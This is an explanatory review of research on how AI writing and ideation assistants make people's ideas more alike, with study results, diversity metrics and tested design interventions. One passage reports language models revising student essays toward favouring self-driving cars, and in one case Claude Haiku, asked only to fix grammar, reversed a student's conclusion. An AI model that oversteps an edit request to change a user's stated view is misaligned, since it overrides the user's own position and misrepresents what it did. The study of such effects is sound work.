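# Design interventions that preserve the diversity of human ideas in AI-assisted thinking

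## How AI assistance makes people's ideas more alike, and why neutral answers may not prevent it

In AI research, homogenization means that different people's ideas or texts become more alike, usually because they use the same few AI models. These are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many people now use to brainstorm, draft and edit. Most of the evidence comes from creative tasks, such as writing short stories, generating product ideas or listing unusual uses for a household object. Fewer experiments deal with political or moral views, though much of the worry is about them. Researchers have also begun to test ways of changing an assistant's design, or how people use it, so that it still helps them without making their ideas more alike.

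In the experiment that drew most attention to this effect, AI also made people's work better, which makes the effect harder to deal with. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, collected stories from 293 people in the United Kingdom who were not chosen for writing skill. Each wrote an eight-sentence story for young adults about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote alone. A second group could click a button to get one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, and a third group could get up to five. Nobody could chat with the model or paste its text into the story. Of the writers who had the button, 88.4% used it at least once.

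Six hundred other people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had help. Stories by writers with access to one AI idea scored 5.4% higher on novelty than stories by people working alone, and those by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher. Ratings of usefulness, which here meant roughly whether a story suited its readers and might be published, rose by 3.7% and 9.0%. Writers who had done poorly on a word test of creativity gained the most, and those who had done well gained almost nothing.

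But the stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser turned each story into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents what a text is about, and measured its similarity to the average of the other stories in its group on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised the similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of people who wrote alone spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases are about a tenth of that range. A reader of a single story would not notice the change. Doshi and Hauser compared the situation to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by taking the AI's idea, but the range of stories available to readers narrows as more writers do so.

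### Collective diversity and individual range

Collective diversity and individual range, which people often confuse, did not move together in this experiment. Collective diversity is how much the ideas in a pool differ from one another, where the pool is everything a group produced on one task under one condition. Individual range is how many different ideas or views one person meets or considers. Suppose that five people each think up three ideas alone, and no two ideas are the same. Each person has a range of three, and the pool holds fifteen ideas. If all five are instead given the same AI-written list of ten ideas, each person's range rises to ten, but the pool shrinks to ten.

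Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, compared people who brainstormed with ChatGPT and people who used Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with short prompts for artists who are stuck. Individual ChatGPT users produced sets of ideas about as varied as those of individual card users, but ideas from different ChatGPT users were more alike than ideas from different card users. So a person can't tell from the variety in her own list whether other people are coming up with the same ideas.

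### How large the effect is

The most recent pooled estimate comes from *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, a preprint by de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) that combines 61 effect sizes from 19 studies comparing people working with generative AI to people working without it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as d = 0.334, about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average score with AI is higher than roughly 63% of the scores without it. The effect is small by the usual conventions in psychology, but it held up when the researchers varied their analysis, and publication bias (the tendency of journals to publish positive results and leave out null ones) did not explain it.

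De Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the experiments by task into divergent thinking, idea generation, writing and visual art. A divergent thinking task is very open, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip, while an idea generation task sets a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. Homogenization was strongest in idea generation. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that they found no strong evidence of differences among the other three. The idea generation result is slightly uncomfortable because committees, companies and governments mostly face defined problems.

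Two further findings rest on only a few studies. People's ideas stayed somewhat more alike on new tasks they did after they had stopped using the AI. Outside the laboratory, published essays and artworks also became slightly more alike after AI tools became common. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* makes a similar before-and-after comparison using 372,793 personal statements from applicants to four American universities. After the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the essays used a wider vocabulary, but their ideas and themes became less distinct. Other changes in admissions over the same years could also have affected the essays, so the comparison makes the laboratory result more believable but doesn't show how much of the change AI caused.

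An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a much larger loss of diversity, with g = −0.86, which is on nearly the same scale as d. But its 28 studies, with 8,214 participants, covered three questions, and only one was about the diversity of AI-assisted ideas. It also drew on about a year's less research, so the smaller figure is the better guide for now.

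One large experiment found that AI ideas can instead make people's ideas more diverse collectively. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 800 volunteers from over 40 countries, many recruited through a newsletter for creative professionals and internet forums on writing and AI. Each volunteer saw example ideas and then gave one creative use for a tire, a pair of pants, a shoe, a table or a bottle. Depending on the condition, the examples included no ideas from ChatGPT-3.5, a few, or many. The rest came from earlier participants in the same condition, so ideas could pass from one person to the next. A few AI examples had no effect. Many AI examples did not change the creativity of individual ideas, but they increased collective diversity and made it grow faster from one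 round to the next.

This doesn't refute the meta-analysis, because participants in the experiment only glanced at ideas before writing their own, without working with an assistant. The control group also saw what their predecessors had just written, which can make people's ideas more alike as much as any chatbot can. By comparison, ideas from outside the group may have provided fresh material. The object task was also very open-ended, and de Rooij and Biskjaer found weaker homogenization in such tasks than in idea generation. Ashkinaze and colleagues do rule out the view that AI ideas narrow a pool wherever they appear. The effect depends on what people would otherwise have looked at and how they take the ideas in, both of which a designer can influence.

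### Three causes

The simplest cause is that users draw on the same source. A language model generates text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on an enormous body of existing writing, so it produces common ideas more often than rare ones. Developers then also train the model on people's ratings of its answers, and *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) cites evidence that this step further reduces the variety of style and expression in the model's output. Two strangers who type similar requests therefore get overlapping suggestions, whereas the members of an ordinary group each draw on different books, jobs and conversations.

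A model's stock of ideas is narrow even before a human user is involved. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pools five datasets that compare people's ideas with ideas from GPT-3 or GPT-4. The smallest comparison it describes has 54 human and 30 GPT-4 business ideas, while another has 1,781 human and 1,710 GPT-4 responses. In all five, the model's ideas were more alike than the people's. The effect ranged from small (d = 0.38) to very large (d = 5.54). The average difference was 0.09 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.14. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are old models by now, but *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports that three families of models all fell short of every human pool tested, and that models from different companies tend to resemble one another.

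A shared source of suggestions matters more because people often stay close to the first example they see, a tendency psychologists knew about long before chatbots and call fixation. Suppose a writer who wants a story about the sea reads about a girl who finds a map in a bottle. The stories she then thinks of have maps, girls or bottles in them, and she may change every detail and still write something similar to the example. Doshi and Hauser found that when writers had access to one AI idea, their stories were 5.2% closer to that idea than the stories of people who wrote alone were to a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic.

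Fixation makes a pool of ideas uniform only when many people fix on the same thing at about the same time. If a thousand writers each fixed on a different example, their stories would stay different from one another, perhaps more so than if they had seen no examples. Some designs therefore don't try to reduce fixation but change what each user sees, while others keep the same suggestions and change when people see them.

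The remaining cause is effort. Accepting a suggestion takes a few seconds. Rejecting it means starting over, the result may well be worse, and nobody is rewarded for making the group's ideas more varied, so reasonable people accept the suggestion. The analyses of incentives in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* also suggest that homogenization may spread even where people know how it harms the group. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that when examples were labeled "AI", participants borrowed more from them on the harder objects, as one would expect if people were saving effort, though they call this speculative because they had only five objects to compare.

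Of the three accounts, the effort account has the least direct support, but it is the only one that explains why people who could easily ask for more ideas mostly don't. In the group that could request up to five ideas from GPT-4, writers asked for 2.55 on average, and only about a quarter requested all five.

### What a neutral answer can and cannot do

On contested questions, developers have mostly worried about a different danger, that an assistant might push its users toward one side. Their remedy is a neutral answer that sets out the main views, favours none, and is much the same for every user. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 both take roughly this approach to political questions, on which the assistant should describe the significant views fairly and, by default, not argue for any of them.

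Neutrality concerns where an answer stands. Homogenization concerns how far apart the users stand after they have read it, and the one need not affect the other. A toy model makes this plain. Put opinions on a scale from −10 to 10, and suppose that each reader moves a fraction *w* of the way from his old view toward the position *a* of the answer:

new view = (1 − *w*) × old view + *w* × *a*

With *w* = 0.25, two readers who start at −8 and 6 end up at −6 and 4.5 if the answer is perfectly balanced (*a* = 0), and at −3.5 and 7 if it is as partisan as possible (*a* = 10). The partisan answer moves both readers to the right, but the gap between them shrinks from 14 to 10.5 with either answer. This is because *a* cancels when one reader's new view is subtracted from the other's, leaving the old gap times (1 − *w*). In this model, a balanced answer keeps the average opinion near where it was,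 provided it started near the middle, but narrows the spread as much as a partisan answer does.

People do not always follow a balanced answer. A reader may pick out the arguments for the side he already favoured and leave with his view intact or hardened. In that case *w* is close to zero and the spread of positions survives. But everyone on his side has picked from the same list, so they hold their old conclusion for the same three or four reasons, in much the same words, and they all miss any argument the model left out. A neutral answer can also broaden an individual's thinking, since somebody who had only ever met one view of a question now meets several. However, as in the example of the five people and the list of ten, everyone meets the same ones.

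Sourati and colleagues argue that language models narrow ideas toward the norms and values of English-speaking, wealthy, highly educated people, whose views then look like a consensus, rather than toward a neutral center. If they are right, an answer may weigh four main positions fairly and still have drawn all four from a fairly small part of the world.

The most direct evidence of how AI assistance affects people's stated views comes from an essay experiment by Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to use as they liked. About half of those with access used it only for information or advice, or not at all. The other half,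 about 27 people, had it write much of the text. A larger model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, arguing that it doesn't, or neutral.

Heavy users wrote neutral essays more often than people without AI did, and the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.017). The paper's summary describes this as a "nearly 70% increase". The exact figure is 68.9%, and it is a relative increase in the share of essays that were neutral. For example, if 30 in every 100 essays were neutral without AI, an increase of 68.9% would bring the number to about 51. The paper's introduction mentions a "70% change in the argumentative stance of essays", which could mislead readers into thinking that 70% of the writers gave up a position.

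The link between heavy AI use and neutral essays should be treated with caution, because access to the model was assigned at random but participants chose how much to use it. People without a strong opinion on money and happiness may be more likely to let the model write the essay, and they might have written something noncommittal anyway. The study also didn't record what participants believed beforehand, so it can't fully support the paper's conclusion that the essays fail to convey their actual opinions. Other results are consistent with that conclusion, though. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without AI did, but were just as satisfied with them. When the researchers mapped the essays' embeddings, those of heavy users formed a tight cluster in a region that contained no unaided essays, while those of people who had only consulted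 the model were as spread out as those of people without access. Heavy users also reported struggling with the writing about as much as everyone else, which is unexpected if reduced effort explains the neutral essays.

In this experiment, the neutrality of the AI's answers carried over into the essays people handed in. When every essay surveys both sides and declines to choose, the essays are alike, however fair each one may be.

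Defenders of neutrality reasonably reply that the alternative is worse. An assistant that takes sides also narrows the spread, and it moves the average too, as the partisan answer did in the toy model. It can do this to millions of people who never asked for an opinion. The second half of the same paper shows how easily that happens. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) revise them in line with an expert's comments. The models moved the essays a lot in one direction, whereas human revisions had moved them a little in all directions. From reading the results, the researchers judged that the models' changes favoured the cars. In one case, Claude Haiku was told only to fix the grammar, but it changed a student's statement that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks to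 say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

Some convergence is useful, however. Sourati and colleagues grant that too much diversity makes it harder for people to coordinate and understand each other, and when a question has a known answer, ideally everyone would reach it. Neutral answers are still worth giving because they guard against bias, but relying on them is not enough, since they leave all three causes above in place: everyone still reads the same text, reads it first, and can save time by adopting it.

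Researchers have tested five kinds of design that address those causes more directly: having people form their own ideas before consulting the model, giving different users different suggestions, showing users which ideas are already common, asking questions instead of supplying answers, and steering the assistant toward the user's existing position.

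## Measuring the diversity of a pool of ideas

To find out whether a design keeps people's ideas diverse, researchers need a single number for the diversity of the whole pool. They usually compute it from text embeddings, which Doshi and Hauser used to compare the stories in their study. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred long, that a small language model produces from a text. The model is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so "Use a shoe as a plant pot" and "grow herbs in an old boot" should get similar lists even though they share almost no words.

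Each list defines an arrow whose direction represents the meaning of the text. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

### Centroid distance

The centroid of a group of embeddings is their average. The standard measure compares each idea with the centroid of all the others in its pool:

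centroid distance of an idea = 1 − cosine similarity between its embedding and the average of all the other embeddings

A pool's collective diversity is the average of these distances. Each distance runs from one idea to the average of the others, because in a small pool, including the idea itself would pull that average toward it and make the idea look more typical than it is.

The arithmetic is the same in two dimensions as in several hundred. Suppose three ideas are arrows of length 1 at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. For the idea at 0 degrees, the average of the other two points at 90 degrees. The cosine of 90 degrees is 0, so the distance is 1. The idea at 120 degrees also scores 1, by symmetry. The idea at 60 degrees points the same way as the average of its neighbours, so it scores 0, and the mean for the pool is about 0.67. If the ideas are at 0, 10 and 20 degrees instead, the outer two score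 about 0.03 each, the middle one scores 0, and the mean is about 0.02.

Centroid distance ranks the two pools correctly, but the middle idea's score is misleading. That idea nearly repeats its neighbours in the narrow pool, but nobody else had anything like it in the wide pool. It still scores zero there because it lies between two other ideas. Centroid distance measures how far an idea is from the average rather than how rare it is, so it is a poor way to identify original individuals.

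A common variant, average pairwise distance, avoids this problem by comparing every idea with every other idea separately. The middle idea then scores 0.5 in the wide pool and 0.015 in the narrow one. The wide pool as a whole scores 0.83, and the narrow pool scores 0.03.

However, neither measure shows how many distinct ideas a group has. Suppose four people have four different ideas, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, while in another group two people have the idea at 0 degrees and two have the one at 180. The second group has half as many ideas, but both groups score 2 on centroid distance and 1.33 on pairwise distance. This is an extreme case, since real texts rarely point in opposite directions. Still, political questions need care, because a public that repeats two opposed positions could look as diverse as one that holds four.

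Other measures come closer to counting ideas. In *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, Moon, Green and Kushlev analysed 2,200 college admissions essays using a "diversity growth rate", which is based on how much each additional essay adds to the collection's diversity. Researchers can also sort answers into concepts and measure how often two people gave the same one.

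### What can distort the score

Embeddings reflect wording and style as well as ideas. If two people have the same idea and one writes it as a joke and the other as a memo, the difference in style increases the distance between their embeddings, although the pool contains no additional idea. Conversely, a chatbot that gives everyone's text the same polish can make a pool look more uniform even if the underlying ideas are as different as before.

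The result depends on which text the researchers embed. Participants' explanations of their ideas may contain more shared phrasing, or more personal detail, than the ideas themselves. In an experiment on metaphors, described in the next section, the researchers embedded the ideas both with and without explanations. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, compared stories by people and by language models as full texts and then as one-sentence plot summaries. The models' stories were more alike than the people's in both comparisons, but the gap was smaller for the plot summaries, so part of the similarity was in the prose.

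Bad answers also raise a diversity score, because someone who misreads the task or types nonsense to finish early produces a text very different from everyone else's. *Clinical Summaries of Social Media Timelines for Mental Health Monitoring*, which compares summaries by people and by language models, lists clumsy language and invented, irrelevant content among the possible causes of high linguistic diversity. A design that confuses its users could therefore seem to protect diversity.

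Embeddings can also miss differences of opinion, because they mostly reflect what a text is about. An essay for a tax and an essay against it can have similar embeddings. To measure whether people's positions have converged, researchers need to classify the positions separately, as Abdulhai and colleagues did with the essays on money and happiness in their study.

Each idea's score depends on every other idea in the pool, so an analysis that treats the scores as independent observations will overstate the certainty of its results. People who contribute many ideas can also dominate a pool. To address this, Azad and Baten repeatedly drew a random sample of people and took one answer from each.

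### College essays with more varied words and less varied ideas

The study of essays by 372,793 college applicants shows how much the level of measurement matters. Its latest version, *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening in the AI Era*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, measures diversity among words, among the sentences within an essay, and between whole essays. After ChatGPT's release, diversity fell among sentences and between essays, but someone who measured only vocabulary would have concluded that it was rising. Only the comparison between essays measures collective diversity in the sense used here.

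The researchers registered their hypothesis in advance and added evidence over several versions of the study. The first, *Impersonal Statements*, covered 83,160 applicants. A later version, with over 160,000 essays, added checks that, according to *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, ruled out earlier trends and the effects of the pandemic. Those checks alone would not rule out the effect of another change soon after ChatGPT's release. For example, in June 2023 the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions but still let applicants write about how race had affected their lives. The ruling may have changed what some applicants wrote, and the shifts in the study were largest among minority applicants.

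A before-and-after comparison also can't show who used AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) uses commercial AI detection software to examine nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program in public policy. In the latest admissions cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that was probably written mainly by AI. But the paper cites an estimate that only about 8–10% of the text in essays sent to one engineering school looked AI-generated in the first year after ChatGPT's release. The "after" group in a before-and-after comparison therefore mixes AI-assisted writing with a lot of unaided writing, which would make the effect on AI users look smaller than it is.

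Three controlled experiments help with both problems. Moon and colleagues report that using AI itself made words more varied and ideas less varied, including among applicants from the main study. According to a column in the Greek newspaper To Vima, students uploaded admissions essays they had written before 2022 and had AI either revise them or write new ones. Both methods had this effect, but the revised essays stayed more distinct from one another than the new ones. If the column describes the experiments correctly, this is some evidence that it matters whether the model writes from scratch or revises the person's own text.

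The experiments also suggest why essays can gain variety in words while losing variety in ideas. The two tend to go together in human writing, but Moon and colleagues found that this link was weaker or even reversed in the models' writing. Readers who take rich vocabulary as a sign of original thought will therefore misjudge AI-assisted work. Raters did find the essays written after ChatGPT more creative, and the greater variety of words accounted for the higher ratings. It outweighed the loss of varied ideas even when raters considered many essays together, so creativity ratings can't replace a measure of collective diversity, even if the raters see the whole pool.

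### Predicting the loss before a tool is released

All these studies require people to have already used the AI. Azad and Baten propose a cheaper test that a developer could run before release. If many users will draw on one model, the developer can give it the same request many times, with no users involved, and measure how much its answers repeat one another. People's ideas also overlap, more on some tasks than on others, so the test compares the model's answers with those that unaided people gave to the same task.

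They put the similarity of each pair of answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and average it, once for the people and once for the model. Then they compute a ratio:

relative diversity = (1 − average similarity of the model's answers) / (1 − average similarity of people's answers)

A ratio of 1 or more means the model's answers are at least as diverse as people's. For smartphone slogans, the average similarity was about 0.60 among people's answers and 0.93 among answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the ratio was roughly 0.07 / 0.40, or 0.18.

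The human answers were 87 very short stories from Reddit, 3,047 unusual uses for five objects by 109 people, and 659 slogans by 95 Americans. Azad and Baten compared them with answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, collecting 50 answers from each model for each story prompt, object or product. None of the three is now its developer's newest model. The table gives the ratios, including those from two alternative measures.

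| Task and measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, full text | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Stories, plot summary | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Object uses, embedding of the answer | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Object uses, same concept or not | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Slogans, embedding of the slogan | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Every ratio is below 1, and in the three rows based on embeddings of the answers themselves, every 95% confidence interval is entirely below 1. But the size of the shortfall varies widely. On object uses, Gemini's answers look about a third less diverse than people's when measured by comparing embeddings, but only 6% less diverse when measured by how often two answers express the same concept. The two scales aren't equivalent, since two answers picked at random seldom share a concept, whoever wrote them. Still, a developer could make the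 same model look fairly good or fairly bad by choosing the measure. No model was best throughout. GPT-5.4 was far behind the others on slogans but ahead of Claude on object uses.

Azad and Baten also use a model from game theory to work out when it would pay a person to use such a tool. The cost of being less distinctive is

cost = *γ* × (1 − exp(−*XΔ*))

where *γ* is how much a distinctive result is worth to the user, *X* is the number of other people using the same tool, and *Δ* is how much higher the average similarity is among the model's answers than among people's (zero if it is no higher). For GPT-5.4's slogans *Δ* is 0.331. With one other user, the tool would have to bring benefits worth 28% of *γ* to be worth using, and with ten others 96%. The direction of this result is plausible, because a slogan that nobody else has loses value as more people use the same source. The percentages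 are much less secure. The formula treats *Δ* as though it were the chance of a clash with another user, but a difference between average similarity scores is not a probability.

The paper measures how repetitive a model is, but it also doesn't test whether the models with the lowest ratios cause the greatest loss of diversity among their users. Azad and Baten acknowledge that the interface, users' expertise, and what users accept or edit also affect the final work. These factors can matter a lot. The models' stories in this paper were far more alike than people's, but Doshi and Hauser found only a small increase in similarity among writers who had seen AI ideas, and in the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, many AI examples made the pool more diverse. The ratio is probably most useful for comparing versions of a tool and deciding which to test on people.

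Even for that, a developer would have to check quality separately. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, and the ratio was higher at the highest temperature tested than at the lowest in all nine combinations of model and task. More random answers may be more inventive or just worse, and the ratio doesn't show which.

### What a test of an intervention has to report

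A convincing test needs at least two comparison groups, one working without AI and one using an ordinary chatbot. Suppose the average centroid distance is 0.40 when people work alone, 0.34 with an ordinary chatbot and 0.38 with a new design. The new design recovers two thirds of the loss. Researchers need both baselines to see this, because the design would look harmful if compared only with unaided work and successful if compared only with the chatbot. The ordinary chatbot should run on the same model as the new design, because otherwise the difference might come from the model.

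The test must also report the quality of the ideas along with their collective diversity. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,875 essays by people alone, by AI alone, and by people and AI together under three prompting strategies, and found large gains in quality together with homogenization. Quality scores alone would have missed the homogenization. Diversity scores are also insufficient on their own, since a design can score well by giving so little help that people might as well work unaided. The raters should judge the ideas without knowing which group they came from, and should score usefulness separately from creativity, because vocabulary strongly affected the creativity ratings of the college essays.

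## Having people form their own ideas before they consult the model

The simplest of these designs is a human-first workflow, which leaves the model unchanged but has the person form an idea before the model contributes anything. A developer can enforce this by hiding the chatbot until the user has typed something, and a teacher can do it by asking for an outline before students open their laptops.

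Having people form their own ideas first should help for two reasons. A person can't become fixated on an example she hasn't seen, so the idea she starts with is at least free of the model's influence. Her idea also changes the request she gives the model. Similar requests get overlapping replies, but if people each begin with a sentence about their own story, their requests will differ and the replies should overlap less.

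Forming an idea before consulting the model helps preserve diversity only if the person keeps her idea after seeing what the model can offer, and the model develops it without turning it into something more common. Even then, people's unaided ideas overlap, so this approach can at best restore the diversity that people would have produced alone.

### Delaying the model

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied when 60 people recruited online could use GPT-4. Each participant had about twenty minutes to list reasons supporting one of two health claims: that excessive daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain illnesses, or that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half the participants had an AI panel on the screen from the start. The other half could not use the AI until they had written and saved at least three ideas of their own.

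The researchers then compared the words in each person's final list with the words in GPT-4's suggestions to that person. The overlap score averaged 0.899 for people who saw the suggestions first and 0.648 for people who had to write three ideas of their own first (p = 0.006). The design accounts for part of this difference. The second group's final lists averaged 5.6 ideas, so about half of a typical list was written before the person saw any suggestions and could not have come from the AI.

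The score also rises with the number of suggestions a person requests. For each idea, the researchers in effect squared its similarity to every suggestion, added the squares and took the square root. An idea with a similarity of 0.3 to each suggestion therefore scores 0.6 if there are four suggestions and 0.9 if there are nine. People who had the panel from the start probably requested more suggestions. If so, some of the gap reflects how much they used the AI rather than how closely they followed it.

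Qin and colleagues found no significant difference in idea diversity (p = 0.189), which they measured as how much the ideas on one person's list differed from one another. They did not compare different people's lists, so the result doesn't show whether order affects homogenization. The late group's pool of ideas was probably more diverse, since people who borrow less from a common source should have less in common.

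Its results on how people felt about their work are firmer. On seven-point scales, people who started without the AI rated their ownership of the ideas higher (4.99 against 3.97), as well as their control over the writing (4.40 against 3.42). Their confidence in their own creativity held steady over the session, while it fell from 5.09 to 4.63 among people who had the AI from the start. One person in that second group wrote, "I didn't feel like I was writing the essay at all." Those who started without the AI took a little over two minutes longer. They also listed more ideas, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

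In that experiment the late group could add the AI's ideas to a list without giving up any of their own, but somebody drafting a single proposal has to choose. Fan, Liu and colleagues, in *Creative Momentum Transfer*, studied this harder case with 247 adults, who spent two rounds of five to seven minutes proposing ways to reduce plastic pollution in cities. Some saw two or three suggestions from GPT-4 in the first round. Others saw the same suggestions only at the start of the second round, and a control group saw none. A heading attributed the suggestions either to AI or to other people.

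The researchers used embeddings to measure how far each proposal was from the suggestions. Once the suggestions appeared, proposals in the late groups moved as much as 0.23 closer to them. Fan and colleagues call this a pivot and associate it with divergent thinking. The participants were all moving toward the same short text, though it may well have felt like a new direction to each of them.

At the end, the average distance from the suggestions was 0.84 in the control group and 0.59 among people who had seen suggestions labeled as AI from the start. The two groups with labeled suggestions averaged 0.61 together, which would put the group that began with their own ideas at about 0.63. So when people knew the suggestions came from an AI, starting with their own idea made little difference to where they finished. The experiment did not measure the distance between participants, but everyone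 saw the same few suggestions, so moving toward them very probably made the proposals more alike. The instructions for the second round invited people to try new angles, which may have made them more willing to give up their first ideas.

Waiting also lowered the ratings of the final proposals, which three experts scored on seven-point scales. The early groups scored highest, followed by the late groups and then the control group. Averages ranged from 4.94 in the control group to 6.01 in the early group with labeled suggestions. The late groups had only one round in which to use the suggestions, so more time might close some of the gap with the early groups.

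Delaying access to the model does little alone to protect the diversity of people's ideas if the model then offers complete alternatives. The kind of help the model may give afterward seems to matter at least as much as the delay.

### AI ideation and AI refinement

A designer can prevent the model from offering ideas that compete with the person's own. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, a preprint by Mengchen Dong and Hiromu Yakura, compares AI ideation, in which the model supplies the idea, with AI refinement, in which it only develops or polishes the person's idea.

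In March 2026, Dong and Yakura recruited 644 writers, 318 of them native English speakers and 326 non-native. Each wrote four metaphors, about a boring class, a disgusting food or drink, a terrible film or TV show, and a messy room. Each metaphor began with "It feels like" and was followed by a reason beginning "This is because". One group wrote alone. In the AI ideation group, GPT-4o offered five metaphors with explanations before the writer had produced anything. In the AI refinement group, the writer first entered a metaphor, and GPT-4o then offered five explanations for it. Writers in both AI groups could adopt, change or ignore the suggestions.

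The researchers compared metaphors on the same topic within each group, measuring similarity as 1 minus the centroid distance, so a higher number means a less diverse pool. Among native speakers, AI ideation raised similarity by 0.036 from about 0.42 (p < 0.001). AI refinement raised it by 0.007, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.516), but the 95% confidence interval extends to 0.027, so some loss of diversity remains possible. In a direct comparison of all the writers in the two AI groups, the refinement pool was significantly more diverse (p < 0.001).

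The design nearly guarantees this result, because the study measured only the metaphors, and in the refinement group the AI never touched them. For native speakers, GPT-4o's instructions prohibited hints before the writer had answered. The comparison therefore tested only whether people think up different metaphors when they expect help with the explanation, and apparently they don't.

In a second measurement that included the explanations, AI refinement raised similarity by 0.046 (p < 0.001) and AI ideation raised it by 0.028 (p = 0.019), but the two did not differ significantly. So there is no sign that refinement homogenized people's full submissions less than ideation did.

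Dong and Yakura interpret this as a convergence of style that leaves the ideas diverse. They are probably right in part, since GPT-4o has a recognizable style. But explanations also contain ideas. If someone compares a boring class to a long wait at an airport, the point might be the discomfort, the announcements nobody understood, or the suspicion that the plane would never leave. In the refinement group, the model proposed that explanation. Embeddings can't separate shared phrasing from shared reasons, and on a political question the reasons are much of what people argue about. If a thousand people each chose their own position on rent control and let one model supply the reasons, they would still disagree, but their arguments would all come from that model.

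### Writers with different native languages

The experiment also tested whether AI assistance reduces what different groups of people add to a pool of ideas. Without AI, non-native writers produced more diverse metaphors than native speakers (average similarity was 0.398 for non-native writers and 0.421 for native speakers, where lower means more diverse), and raters found no significant difference in quality. With AI ideation, the averages rose to 0.451 and 0.457, which narrowed the gap from 0.023 to 0.006. With AI refinement, the gap was 0.018 and still statistically significant. Dong and Yakura take these results as evidence that AI ideation cancels the non-native writers' contribution. The averages are consistent with that interpretation, but their test of whether the gap had shrunk was not significant (p = 0.284).

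The preprint's appendix also contradicts its main text about the refinement group. In the appendix, GPT-4o's instructions for non-native writers include suggesting metaphors along with explanations. This may be a copying mistake, but if it isn't, the non-native writers in that group were not doing pure refinement. The figures of 0.007 and 0.046 are unaffected because they come from native speakers.

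Non-native English speakers who used AI could work with it in English or in their own language, with a translation into English at the end. Of 228 such writers, 84 (37%) chose their own language, and their metaphors were the most diverse. The average similarity was 0.442 for native speakers, 0.427 for non-native speakers working in English and 0.421 for those working in their own language. The two non-native groups therefore differed by only 0.006, and people who prefer their own language may differ in other ways from those who prefer English. Dong and Yakura recommend forming ideas in one's own language and translating late. This is easy to do now that translation costs almost nothing, but researchers still need to test the advice by assigning the language at random.

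### Why a description of the user is not enough

If having people go first helps partly because it gives the model a different starting point, a developer might try to supply that starting point by describing the user to the model instead of asking the user for an idea. Dong and Yakura tried a version of this with simulated writers. They wrote a description of each participant that included age, gender, ethnicity, native language, education, income, political orientation and use of AI, then told GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27b to do the task as that person.

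The best simulated pool, from Claude, was 75.3% as diverse as the pool from people working alone. The researchers then had the simulated non-native speakers write in their native languages, in the same proportions as the real participants, and translate afterward. This increased diversity for every model, especially GPT-4o mini, but Claude's average similarity was still higher than the AI ideation group's (0.528 vs. 0.457). Raising the temperature, which controls randomness, helped only up to a point. GPT-4o mini passed that point at the highest setting, where about one word in seven was gibberish.

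A model seems to get much less information from a writer's background than from the writer's own first idea. A model told that a user is a 31-year-old graduate with left-wing views still has to predict what she would compare a messy room to, and it tends to produce the same few comparisons. Dong and Yakura call the shortfall a structural constraint that better prompting won't remove, but that is too strong a claim to rest on three models, one very short task and analyses they had not planned in advance.

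### What writers give up

The metaphor experiment also gives evidence on whether writers produce better metaphors when the AI goes first. An independent group of 351 people rated the metaphors on scales from 0 to 100 without knowing who had used AI. Compared with working alone, AI ideation raised native speakers' scores by 4.8 points for novelty and surprise and by 3.1 points for aptness and quality of explanation. AI refinement raised them by 2.9 and 3.2 points, respectively. Non-native writers' only significant gain was 3.7 points for aptness and quality of explanation, from AI ideation.

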